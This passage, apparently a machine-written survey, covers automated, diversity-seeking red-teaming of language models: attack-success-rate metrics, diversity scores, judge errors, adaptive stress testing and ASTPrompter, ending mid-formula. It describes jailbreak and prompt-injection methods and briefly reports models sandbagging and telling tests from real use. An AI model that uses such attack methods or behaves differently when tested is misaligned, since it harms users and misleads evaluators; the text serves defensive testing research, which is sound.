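# Diversity-seeking red-teaming of AI systems: searching for rare failures and for likely ones

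## Red-teaming as a search, and how its finds are counted

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails. The name comes from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. In AI, red-teamers write inputs meant to draw out behaviour that the developer has tried to prevent, such as giving instructions for a crime or making a payment that an AI agent's user never asked for. Experts did this by hand at first, and many still do. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used programs and language models to write the inputs, and a single run can try hundreds of thousands of them.

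Nobody can test every possible input, so the hard part of large-scale red-teaming is deciding what to try next. A greedy search, which always continues from whatever has scored best so far, tends to find many versions of one attack. Diversity-seeking methods deliberately spread the search out. Judging whether they work depends heavily on how failures are counted, because "500 failures" may mean 500 weaknesses or one weakness found 500 times. The counting matters more as testing gets harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second International AI Safety Report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

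### One loop, step by step

Every automated set-up has a target, an attacker and a judge. The target is the AI system under test, including settings such as its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. The attacker writes the test inputs and can be a person, a program or another language model. The judge decides whether the target's response counts as a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function that returns 1 or 0. They stress that it is only a stand-in for a careful expert ruling on whether the response broke a stated policy.

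Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe a fairly typical loop. Their target was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and they looked for failures in six categories, among them data theft, misuse of tools and sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). The loop runs like this:

1. **Seeds.** The researchers collect starting prompts from vulnerability databases and the academic literature, with some for each category.
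2. **Proposal.** A language model, working from a separate instruction for each category, writes a first batch of test prompts.
3. **Run.** The program sends each prompt to the target and records the response.
4. **Judgement.** A detector combines word rules, comparison of meaning and signs in the target's behaviour. It gives each prompt and response a score between 0 and 1 per category, and a score above the category's threshold counts as a failure.
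5. **Selection.** The program keeps prompts that raise a score or that differ from the ones it already has, and drops the redundant rest.
6. **Mutation.** The language model rewords the survivors, restructures them or moves them to a new context, and the loop returns to step 3 until the budget is gone or coverage stops growing.

Much of the difference between a diversity-seeking search and a greedy one is in how they select prompts. A greedy search keeps only the top scorers. Wei and colleagues instead maximise the total failure score subject to a cap on the number of prompts, a minimum diversity and a minimum share of categories with at least one failure. An attacker that finds a hundred variants of one jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse) gets a high total score but doesn't meet the diversity and category minimums.

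### Three things "rare" can mean

"Rare failure" can mean different things in red-teaming, and three probabilities help distinguish them. For a prompt x, let q(x) be the probability that an ordinary user writes x, a(x) the probability that the attacker proposes x on any one attempt, and f(x) the probability that the target fails when it receives x.

- **Ordinary users seldom write the prompt** (small q). The target may fail on it every single time, and still almost nobody will see the failure.
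- **The attacker seldom proposes the attack** (small a). This is a fact about the search. Another attacker might try the same thing on every second attempt.
- **The target seldom gives the bad response** (small f). The prompt can be perfectly common, and the failure shows up only if someone sends it again and again.

The failure rate in ordinary use is the sum of q(x)·f(x) over all prompts, where q(x) is the probability that a user sends prompt x and f(x) is the probability that the system fails on it. The attacker's success rate per attempt is the sum of a(x)·f(x), where a(x) is the probability that the attacker tries x. Because the weights q(x) and a(x) are unrelated, we can't estimate how often users will encounter failures from a high attack success rate alone.

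Suppose one user message in a million is a certain odd prompt on which the target always fails, and one in ten is a common prompt on which it fails once in 100,000 times. Each prompt adds one failure per million messages. A tester who thinks of the odd prompt needs only one try to find the failure. The common prompt is easy to think of, but finding its failure takes about 100,000 tries.

### How long plain sampling takes

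If each attempt independently produces a failure with probability p, the first failure takes 1/p attempts on average. This average makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because when p is small, there is still about a 37% chance of finding no failures in 1/p attempts.

If each attempt independently triggers a failure with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 95% gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p for small p, since ln(20) is about 3.0. A failure with probability 1 in 100 therefore takes 100 attempts to find on average, and 299 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a failure with probability 1 in 10,000, these numbers rise to 10,000 and about 30,000.

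Solving the same equation for p gives the "rule of three". If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is roughly 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time. A developer who runs 3,000 prompts without a failure can therefore rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. That is weak assurance for a service with ten million conversations a day, where a rate just under the bound would still mean nearly 10,000 failures daily.

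The bound also holds only for the distribution the trials came from. Three thousand failed attacks limit the success rate of that attacker, but not the failure rate among users. If the attacker adapts as it goes, the bound's assumption that trials are independent also fails. Plain sampling cannot shorten the expected wait of 1/p trials, so a better search has to raise p.

### Success per attempt and success per scenario

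The most common measure in the field is the attack success rate (ASR), which is defined in two ways that can give very different values. ASR per attempt is the share of individual tests in which the target fails. ASR per scenario is the share of goals, or of fixed test situations, in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses ASR per attempt, measured as the fraction of executed tests that bring about the intended harm. *AutoPI* (2026) uses ASR per scenario. Both papers concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they were commands.

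If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chouldechova and colleagues show how this affects published comparisons, such as an earlier study by Huang and colleagues. That study reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for its own method on a Llama 2 model from 2023, against 31% for a rival called GCG, but it sampled 392 responses per prompt for its own method and one for GCG. A prompt that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

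An average per-attempt rate does not determine the per-scenario rate either. Two targets can both have a per-attempt ASR of 20% across a hundred prompts. If one always fails on 20 of the prompts and never on the other 80, its per-scenario ASR after 49 tries per prompt is still 20%. If the other fails a fifth of the time on every prompt, after 49 tries it has failed at least once on practically all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this on Llama 2. As they raised the temperature, the one-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, while the rate over 49 tries climbed. More prompts had moved from an essentially zero chance of failure to a small one, so repeated tries produced failures on more of them.

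They also sent 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B fifty times each at high temperature and got a per-scenario ASR of 83%. In an earlier study, most of the elaborate jailbreaks tried on that model scored below 60%. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different judges and many of the 160 prompts were barely harmful. Still, the result makes repeating the plain prompt a baseline that any new attack ought to beat.

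### Measures of spread

Neither kind of ASR measures whether successful attacks resemble one another. Researchers measure that by comparing the texts of the successful attacks or by sorting the successes into categories and counting the categories.

**Self-BLEU** measures how much wording the attacks share. It uses BLEU, a machine-translation score for how many short runs of words a text shares with reference texts, to score each attack against all the others, then averages the scores. A high value means repetitive wording. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) averages over runs of two to five words and reports one minus the result, so a higher value means more varied wording. An attacker can do well on this measure by paraphrasing a single idea.

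**Mean embedding distance** measures how much texts differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The distance is one minus the average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) over all pairs of texts.

**The Vendi score** estimates how many really different items a set contains. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, define it in three steps. Build an n-by-n table K of the similarity between every two items, with 1 for identical items. Divide by n and find the eigenvalues λ₁ … λₙ, which are never negative and add up to 1. Then compute

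exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The score is n for n items that have nothing in common, and 1 for n copies of one item. If the items fall into groups, with items identical within each group and completely dissimilar between groups, the non-zero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the set. A set with 90 copies of one attack and 10 of another therefore scores exp(0.325), or about 1.4, which is closer to 1 than to 2 because most of the set is the same attack.

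Friedman and Dieng point out a weakness of average distance that simple arithmetic confirms. When items fall into equal and wholly dissimilar groups, a randomly drawn pair differs 50% of the time with two groups, 75% with four and 87.5% with eight. Each doubling of the groups therefore raises the average distance by less, while the Vendi score doubles too because it equals the number of groups.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures. They split diversity into variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items spread over them) and disparity (how far apart the kinds lie). They then built series of datasets in which only one of these changed, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used of the 21, did worse than several others on all three. On real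 text, its average rank correlation with the true order was about half of what it had been on simulated data. Graph Entropy had the highest correlation on real text, at 0.88, and the Vendi score reached 0.77. Results for individual measures also changed with the embedding model. The texts were Wikipedia sentences, not attacks, so the exact ranking may not carry over to attacks. The weakness of mean distance probably does, because their main test used the same small embedding model that Zhao and colleagues had used to score attacks.

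Attackers with similar ASR can differ greatly in diversity. Zhao and colleagues trained three attackers against a small GPT-2 model, now long out of date, and compared them at per-attempt ASRs between 87% and 89%. Self-BLEU diversity was 0.04 for the attacker trained only for success, 0.57 for one with an added novelty reward, and 0.75 for their own method. Mean embedding distance was nearly the same for the last two (0.36 and 0.38), but the Vendi score on the same embeddings was about 45% higher for their method. All of these scores work better for measuring an attacker than for training it, since an attacker rewarded on one of them can learn to game it.

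**Coverage** is the share of items on a fixed list of failure kinds, techniques or paths that have at least one confirmed success. It is easy to understand, but it depends entirely on the list. For example, one strategy of *AutoPI* covered 31 of 34 techniques but only 78 of the 132 sub-techniques under them. Finding a failure that is not on the list does not increase coverage.

**Unique vulnerabilities** are the successes that remain after duplicates are merged. A high ASR "may result from repeatedly exploiting the same weakness", as He and colleagues put it, so they count distinct kinds of success. They describe each test by the harm it aims at, the injection method and the place where the attacker's text enters, such as a mailbox or a calendar. They then count distinct combinations of the three, so two successes that differ only in wording count as one.

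Software testers met the merging problem earlier, in fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of generated inputs until something breaks. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) groups crash reports by root cause, because the usual automatic signatures can count one bug many times or lump several together. It also computes an effective number of defects, which, like the Vendi score, is lower when a few defects account for most of the reports. Where nobody can establish root causes, the count depends on a similarity threshold. In *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026), tightening the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 raised one fuzzer's count of distinct failures from 5,910 to 6,590 with no new failures. The fuzzers' ranking didn't change, so rankings can stay the same even when the totals depend on the threshold.

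### The same ASR with different coverage

Suppose a tester has a list of five kinds of failure and gives each attacker 100 attempts. Every attacker succeeds 20 times. For simplicity, we assume that successes of the same kind are identical texts and that successes of different kinds have nothing in common.

| Attacker | Successes of each kind | ASR per attempt | Coverage | Mean distance | Vendi score |
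|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 20% | 2 of 5 | 0.19 | 1.4 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20% | 5 of 5 | 0.84 | 5.0 |
| C | 16, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 5 of 5 | 0.37 | 2.2 |

A and B have the same ASR, but a developer who repairs everything A found has dealt with only two kinds of failure and doesn't know about the other three. B and C tie on coverage, which doesn't reflect how many successes support each kind. Four of C's five kinds rest on a single success each, and one wrong verdict from the judge would remove any of them.

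C also shows why attackers should be compared on the same number of successes. If, in the long run, 80% of C's successes are of its most common kind and 5% are of each of the others, its expected coverage is 38% with 5 successes, 71% with 20 (so its full coverage in the table was a little lucky) and 96% with 60. B, which spreads its successes evenly, has an expected coverage of 67% with 5. A tester who compared 60 successes from C with 5 from B would wrongly conclude that C searches more broadly. A fair comparison draws the same number of successes at random from each attacker's results and counts the kinds in each draw.

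In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system that attacks software agents, coverage kept growing as the system generated more samples. Coverage here means the number of combinations of risk category and attack strategy with at least one successful attack. A single coverage figure from such a run therefore depends partly on when the run stopped.

Comparing attackers at equal numbers of successes isolates how widely their successes spread, but it ignores how many attempts each attacker needed. An attacker with a per-attempt ASR of 1% needs about 2,000 attempts to collect the 20 successes that A, B and C each got from 100. For a tester with a fixed budget, the useful figure is coverage per query, per dollar or per hour of computing. This figure should account for the judge and for any training of the attacker before the first attack.

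Wei and colleagues gave each method the same query budget. Their loop found 47 validated vulnerabilities, compared with 12 for human experts, 18 for attack templates and 23 for an automated attacker called AdvPrompter. This is good evidence that the loop finds more vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence that it searches more widely, since 47 finds would be more likely than 12 to cover all six categories even if the search were no wider.

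### When the judge is wrong

Everything above takes the judge's verdicts as true. Chouldechova and colleagues give the correction for the simple case of one attempt per prompt and uniform error rates. If the target really fails at rate α, the judge recognises a share TPR of real failures (its true-positive rate) and flags a share FPR of harmless responses (its false-positive rate), then on average

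measured ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

In one of their examples, two targets each fail half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the targets.

When real failures are rare, the judge's false positives can outnumber them. Suppose the target fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge catches 90% of real failures but wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. In 100,000 attempts, the judge flags 90 real failures and 999 harmless responses, so more than nine in ten finds are mistakes.

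These mistakes can easily look like new kinds of failure. Real failures cluster where the target is weak, but false alarms may occur anywhere, so an attacker that searches widely is likely to trigger them in more places. Coverage is especially vulnerable because a single success is enough to count a category as covered. If an attacker makes 100 attempts in each of ten categories against a target that never fails, and the judge has a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given category is 63%. The attacker can therefore expect to "cover" about six of the ten without finding a real failure. Requiring two flags per category lowers that chance to 26%, as long as the judge's errors are independent.

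Responses that an automatic judge marks as harmful often are not. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses to attacks on four open-weight models, all of which a judge had already marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, the human labellers agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases, about 22% (the printed percentages are swapped). On a balanced subset of those responses, four widely used judges scored on average only slightly better than chance. Adding judges did not help much, since on some requests they were nearly unanimous and wrong. The "coin flip" applies only to responses that one judge had already flagged, and accuracy over all responses would look far better. But an attacker's tally consists entirely of flagged responses. In one comparison, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random perturbations of a prompt had the highest attack success rate before correction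 and the lowest after multiplication by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right.

When Zhao and colleagues rescored their attacks with a second classifier not used in training, the score of the attacker trained only for success fell more than those of the diversity-seeking attackers, because it had learned the quirks of the classifier that rewarded it.

Judges also miss real failures, and they can miss every failure that a particular technique finds. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same 900 responses to eight language-model judges and got compliance rates from 1.0% to 24.8%. The small judges tended to label harmful answers "evasive" when the attack had framed them as a story or a historical account. The reference judge found 26 harmful answers among those framed as fiction; two of the small judges found none, and one larger judge found all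 26. None of these verdicts is ground truth, though human labellers found more compliance in a sample than the reference judge did. If either of the two small judges that found none had scored an attacker's attempts, fictional framing would have received no credit, and a search that learns from its judge would have dropped the technique.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack method. A firmer check is sometimes possible for agents. For example, He and colleagues confirm a vulnerability only if fixed rules establish that the harmful action took place (such as the agent calling the e-mail tool with the attacker's arguments) and the action can be traced back to the injected text in the record of the run.

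## What a search can aim for: the likeliest failure, the easiest failure or the full spread

Two testers with the same target and the same judge can find very different failures if their searches have different goals. A search can aim for the failure that users are most likely to run into, the attack that works most reliably, or a representative sample of everything that goes wrong. Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars worked on these goals years before anyone applied them to language models, and they measured how much a search for a single failure misses.

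### The goals as formulas

As before, q(x) is the probability that an ordinary user writes the prompt x, and f(x) is the probability that the target fails on it.

**The likeliest failure** is the most probable input among those that make the target fail:

maximise q(x), subject to x causing a failure.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the search for the likeliest failure from falsification, which looks for any failing input at all. (Cyber-physical systems are machines under software control, such as aircraft and cars.) Its formula for the likeliest failure assumes that an input either causes a failure or doesn't. A language model may fail on the same prompt only one time in fifty, so the natural replacement is to maximise q(x)·f(x), the probability that a user sends prompt x and the target fails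 on it.

**The easiest failure** is the input on which the target fails most often:

maximise f(x).

Without q(x), a string of symbols that no user will ever type counts as much as an everyday question. If the target always responds to an input in the same way, every failing input has f(x) = 1, so they all tie and the search returns whichever one it reaches first.

**The full spread** is a random draw from the failure distribution, which Bayes' rule gives as

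P(x | failure) = q(x)·f(x) / μ,

where μ is the overall failure rate in ordinary use. If one kind of failure makes up 30% of the failures that users meet, it will make up about 30% of a large sample.

The likeliest failure is the highest point of the distribution of failures, as Lipkis and Agogino (2023) explain in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*. A tester who has modelled the whole distribution can therefore read the likeliest failure off it, and *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) gives this as a reason to model the distribution. The tester can't infer the shape of the rest of the distribution from its highest point alone.

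### Why an optimiser returns one failure

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy problem that makes the difference easy to see. A program draws two numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails if the second number is at least 3 and the first is either at least 3 or at most −3. On a graph, the failures fill the top left and top right corners, which are equally probable.

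The most likely failures are at the inner tips of the corners, (3, 3) and (−3, 3). An optimiser that reaches one tip cannot improve its score by finding the other. A sampler puts about half its draws in each corner, so the chance that ten independent draws all land in the same corner is about 1 in 500.

The same thing holds for prompts. Suppose a tester can choose the attacker's whole distribution of proposals, a(x), and scores it by the average of ln(q(x)·f(x)). The best choice is to propose the prompt with the highest q(x)·f(x) every time. If the tester adds the attacker's entropy, −Σ a(x) ln a(x), which grows as the attacker spreads its attempts more evenly, the best choice becomes a(x) = q(x)·f(x)/μ, which is the failure distribution. If only two prompts cause failures, at rates of 3 and 2 per million conversations, the optimiser sends only the first, while the sampler sends the first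 60% of the time and the second 40%.

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) applies the sampling goal to language models. It trains an attacker model to take a response and write a prompt that would produce it. The training objective is optimal when the attacker proposes prompts in proportion to their probability given that response. For example, a request to repeat "over the lazy dog" can produce those words, and so can the prompt "The quick brown fox jumps", so a good sampler should find both.

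Keeping an optimiser's runners-up adds only limited variety. Lipkis and Agogino note that, with enough training, the best solutions "will all be minor variations of the optimum". *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes the same problem in falsification methods, which tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. A tester who wants variety from an optimiser has to restart it from different points or change what it scores. Wei and colleagues did the latter with their minimum diversity requirement.

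### Adaptive stress testing

The best-known method for finding the likeliest failure comes from aviation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, software that warns pilots of approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They wanted probable failures because improbable ones are too easy to find. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into our lane at the last moment, and no design of our car will prevent every such crash.

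Their program controls the environment in a simulated encounter between aircraft, choosing how the pilots fly whenever they aren't following an instruction from ACAS X. Its reward for each choice is the logarithm of that choice's probability under a statistical model of real air traffic. At the end, it gets a large bonus if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other (a near mid-air collision). Otherwise it gets a penalty that increases with the distance between them at their closest point. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the sequences of choices that end in a near-collision, the most likely one has the highest total reward.

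The program can also use the penalty for missing to compare two safe flights and see which came closer to a failure. A tree search uses these scores to return to promising sequences of choices, and it adds a bonus for choices it has rarely tried.

Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters they searched, and in 25 of 100 encounters with three aircraft. Plain random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In one of the three-aircraft failures, the software directed all three to climb at the same rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it, which suggests that the method finds faults engineers consider real.

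These searches found several kinds of failure, but the variety came largely from the 100 different starting positions, and the researchers sorted the results into kinds by hand. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues looked for cases in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting positions and found 28 near-collisions, which came from only 10 of the positions. When they looked for cases in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not, they found 39, from 22 positions. TCAS therefore did 39% worse counted by paths, but more than twice as badly counted by starting positions.

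In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) give two uses for finding the most likely failure. It gives engineers something to fix, and its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. The bound holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and they warn that the search can get stuck at a local one. The bound also applies to each failure separately, not to their combined probability.

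The probability of a single path is also easy to misread. Lee and colleagues give a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one exact sequence of movements that ends in a near-collision. If one aircraft turns slightly more sharply, that is another path with its own density. The risk depends on all such paths together, so the tiny figure does not mean that a near-collision will never happen. Lipkis and Agogino object to using these densities as measures of risk even in comparisons, because a density does not show how many similar failures there are.

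### Sampling the whole failure distribution

Delecki and colleagues built their method, diffusion-based failure sampling, to return the full spread. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into samples that resemble its training data, by removing a little noise at a time. The difficulty is that failures are rare, so at first there are hardly any to train on. The method gets round this by moving towards failure in stages:

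1. Draw 10,000 disturbances, such as sensor errors, from the ordinary noise model and simulate the system with each.
2. Rank the runs by how close they came to failure, and set a threshold that the closest half (or 30%, in the hardest problem) have passed.
3. Train the diffusion model on runs beyond the threshold, each labelled with how close it came.
4. Ask the model for new disturbances at levels between the threshold and actual failure, simulate them, and return to step 2 until the threshold reaches failure.

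The model learns to imitate the whole batch of near-failures, so its training does not favor dropping one corner of the toy problem when the other scores equally well.

One test used a simulated lunar lander with errors in its readings of position and orientation. The lander fails if it touches down outside the landing pad, which happens about once in 1.8 million runs. To build a reference list of real failures, the researchers ran two billion plain simulations, the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core, and took 1,000 failures from them. Coverage in this test is the share of those 1,000 failures that are close to at least one of a method's samples.

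| Problem | Method | Samples that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | Diffusion-based sampling | 67% | 88% |
| F-16 autopilot | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 autopilot | Diffusion-based sampling | 69% | 98% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing has a higher success rate than the diffusion model, but nearly all the failures it finds lie in one small region. With 100,000 simulations, the diffusion model comes near most of the real failures. Plain sampling would usually have found no failures with the same number of simulations.

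The comparison is somewhat unfair to adaptive stress testing, which wasn't meant to cover the full distribution of failures. Each problem also had a single starting position, so the method couldn't find varied failures by restarting from different positions, as it did for Lee and colleagues. The F-16 failures didn't fall into visibly separate groups, so low coverage there means a narrow sample of one broad kind of failure.

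In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) extended the method to varied starting positions, for a car crossing an intersection while another car approaches. When the other car came from the south, 707 million plain simulations produced 1,028 collisions. Collisions occurred in 21% of the diffusion model's samples, more than 100,000 times the natural rate, and the model covered 80% of the real collisions. When the other car came from the north, only 0.48% of samples ended in a collision, about six times the natural rate. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the failures, reached 1.3% there but covered only 48% of the real collisions, compared with 90% for the diffusion model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which a model that samples less certain kinds of failure also produces more runs that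 turn out safe.

Optimising and sampling also combine well. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) describes a program that first searches for a likely failure and then makes random changes to it. The program proposes one small change at a time and rejects it if the system no longer fails. If the system still fails, the program always accepts a more probable path, and accepts a less probable one with a probability equal to the new path's probability divided by the current path's. The rule uses only this ratio, so the unknown failure rate μ cancels out, and in the long run the accepted paths follow the failure distribution. This can take a very large number of steps, though. In the toy problem, a search that starts in one corner would have to jump across a wide safe region to reach the other, so the program would still need a starting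 point in each corner.

Testers of language models lack some of what makes these methods work. Sensor errors have an explicit noise model, whereas q(x) for a chatbot is at best estimated from past conversations. A simulator can measure that two aircraft missed each other by 600 feet, but a judge's score is a much less precise measure of how close a response came to being harmful. Nobody has a reference list of 1,000 randomly drawn failures for a new language model, so coverage in this strict sense usually can't be measured.

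### ASTPrompter: failing prompts that are probable as text

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended adaptive stress testing to language models in *ASTPrompter*. Their main target was the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, a 2024 model, before any training to refuse requests. The attacker was a second copy of the same model. Each test began with a harmless Reddit conversation and ran for three rounds. In each round, the attacker added a few words and the target continued the text.

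The attacker's reward has three parts:

α·U(reply) + ζ·U(attack and reply together) + γ·ln p(attack)/length.

U is the probability that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, assigns to the text being unsafe, and p is the probability that the target would have written the attacker's words. The attacker writes two continuations, the program ranks them by this reward, and training makes the higher-ranked one more likely. In Lee and colleagues' method, the bonus for a failure is meant to outweigh everything else, so probability only decides between failures. In this method, the weights α, ζ and γ balance failure against probability, so a very natural prompt that causes no failure can still earn a moderate reward.

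Hardy and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) 5.1 times higher than one baseline's, and inputs 2.1 times more likely than those of a different baseline. In the results below, ASR is the share of replies that the classifier rated more likely unsafe than safe. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. A value of 40 means that each next token (a word or part of a word) was about as hard for the model to predict as a random pick from 40 equally likely tokens.

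| Attacker | ASR per attempt | Typical perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 39 |
| Model trained on prompts that draw toxic text | 7.4% | 34 |
| AdvPrompter | 5.7% | 83 |
| Human-written attacks | 3.0% | 72 |
| Untrained copy of the target | 2.6% | 21 |

The roughly fivefold gain in attack success rate is over the model trained on toxic prompts, whose text was slightly more probable than ASTPrompter's. The factor of 2.1 fits the comparison with AdvPrompter, and it is a per-token figure, not the ratio of whole-prompt probabilities. All the results come from one training run, and the classifier used to judge the replies was also used to reward the attacker. Even so, the gap in attack success rate is wide, and ASTPrompter achieved it without using strange text.

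Varying γ showed that an attacker with less incentive to sound natural produced odder text as it improved. Yet within each method's output, the more natural prompts succeeded more often. These findings are compatible because a search for success alone can produce odd text even where ordinary wording would have worked at least as well.

Hardy and colleagues give three reasons to search for likely prompts. Users may write them without meaning any harm, filters that block high-perplexity text won't catch them, and they should be more useful as training examples. The first reason depends on whether prompts that a language model rates as likely are also ones its users are likely to write, and the paper's own results give some reason for doubt. The human-written attacks had more than three times the perplexity of the untrained model's text. Their writers were trying to provoke a chatbot, so they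 weren't ordinary users, but real messages also contain typing errors, slang and pasted tables to which a model assigns low probability. A search for low perplexity may therefore find prompts the target model is likely to generate rather than prompts its users are likely to write.

### Likely failures against rare ones

The argument for starting with likely failures is strong when harm comes from accidents and people use the system in stable ways. A fault that a thousand people meet every day deserves attention before one that might never occur. But searching for the likeliest failure gives poor guidance in several situations.

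When a system is deployed at scale, many rare failures can together outnumber the likeliest one. Suppose a service has ten million conversations a day, and its likeliest failing prompt turns up once in every 100,000 of them, causing 100 failures a day. If 10,000 other failing prompts each turn up once in ten million conversations, together they add 10,000 failures a day. Fixing the likeliest failure would then remove about 1% of the total, even though every other failing prompt is a hundred times rarer.

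Severity also changes how failures rank. If h(x) is the harm done when the target fails on x, the expected harm is the sum of q(x)·f(x)·h(x). A failure that is a thousand times rarer but ten thousand times worse therefore contributes ten times as much. Lee and colleagues gave this reason for studying extremely unlikely near-collisions. A likelihood term in the reward pulls the search away from such cases unless the tester also adds severity.

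Attackers choose their inputs, so q(x) hardly matters to them. They want a high f(x) and will use gibberish if it works. Hardy and colleagues accept that a search that doesn't account for perplexity may be useful for finding worst-case attacks. Rare prompts can also become common once published, so thousands of people may copy a jailbreak that nobody had written a week earlier.

Finally, the way a system is used can change. If a company opens its chatbot to a new country or connects it to e-mail, q(x) changes while the target stays the same. Lipkis and Agogino describe a similar problem with errors in the model of the environment. If that model leaves out even a small correlation between one moment and the next, random sampling can have practically no chance of finding a real kind of failure. They add that testers who steer the search towards the failures they expect may miss unknown ones,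 which could be the most serious. Sampling from the failure distribution doesn't solve this, because that distribution also depends on q(x). Testers therefore have to spend some attempts on inputs that look improbable under the current estimate of q(x).

It makes sense to fix the most likely failure first, and the easiest failure shows what a determined attacker could do today. But a developer who has found only these two can't know how many other kinds of failure remain.

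### Dividing 400 attempts among four strategies

A calculation shows what a tester gives up by searching for more kinds of failure. Suppose the tester can make 400 attempts using four attack strategies. Each strategy exposes a different kind of failure, and their success rates per attempt are 0.40, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.005.

| Division of the 400 attempts | Expected successes | Expected kinds found | Chance of finding the rarest kind |
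|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first strategy | 160 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 100 on each | 52 | 3.3 | 39% |
| Inverse to the success rate (4, 15, 76, 305) | 6 | 3.2 | 78% |
| Best fixed split for kinds (11, 40, 125, 224) | 12 | 3.6 | 67% |
| Drop each strategy after its first success | 4 | 3.8 | 81% |

Once greedy search has found the best strategy, it spends all its attempts on that one. It gets by far the most successes but finds only one kind of failure. Splitting the attempts equally across the strategies gets a third as many successes but finds more than three kinds of failure on average.

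The inverse split gives each strategy about 1.5 expected successes. It doubles the chance of finding the rarest kind, from 39% to 78%, but the average number of kinds found falls slightly. It also leaves only four attempts for the first strategy, which creates a 13% chance of missing the most obvious failure, so it would be wise to give the easy strategies a few more attempts. The split in the fourth row does this and yields more kinds on average than either the equal or the inverse split, but the tester would have to know the success rates in advance.

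The method in the last row doesn't require such knowledge. The tester rotates through the strategies and retires each one as soon as it succeeds. Finding all four kinds this way takes about 262 attempts on average, and the chance of finding them within 400 is 81%. The main weakness is errors by the judge, since one false alarm retires a strategy that hasn't found anything. Requiring a second success would again help, but it would take more attempts.

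Real attackers face the same choice without knowing how many kinds there are. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate small add-on to a language model for each of several attack styles, such as manipulation or slang. A bandit algorithm, which divides attempts among options with unknown success rates, then chose the style to use on a given target. With enough attempts for exploration, this gave a higher ASR per scenario, measured over ten tries, than earlier methods. The bandit's choices also show which styles the target is weakest against. But a bandit explores to find what works best and then shifts its attempts there, so it aims for the easiest failure. A tester who wants all four kinds would have to reward it for something else.

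### Unusual attacks in natural language

A search rewarded for novelty has a cheap way to earn it. Random characters differ from every earlier attack, and so does a sentence with its words shuffled. For this reason most diversity-seeking methods also penalise unnatural text, often with a term like the last one in ASTPrompter's reward. A typical score is

success + β·novelty + γ·ln p(x),

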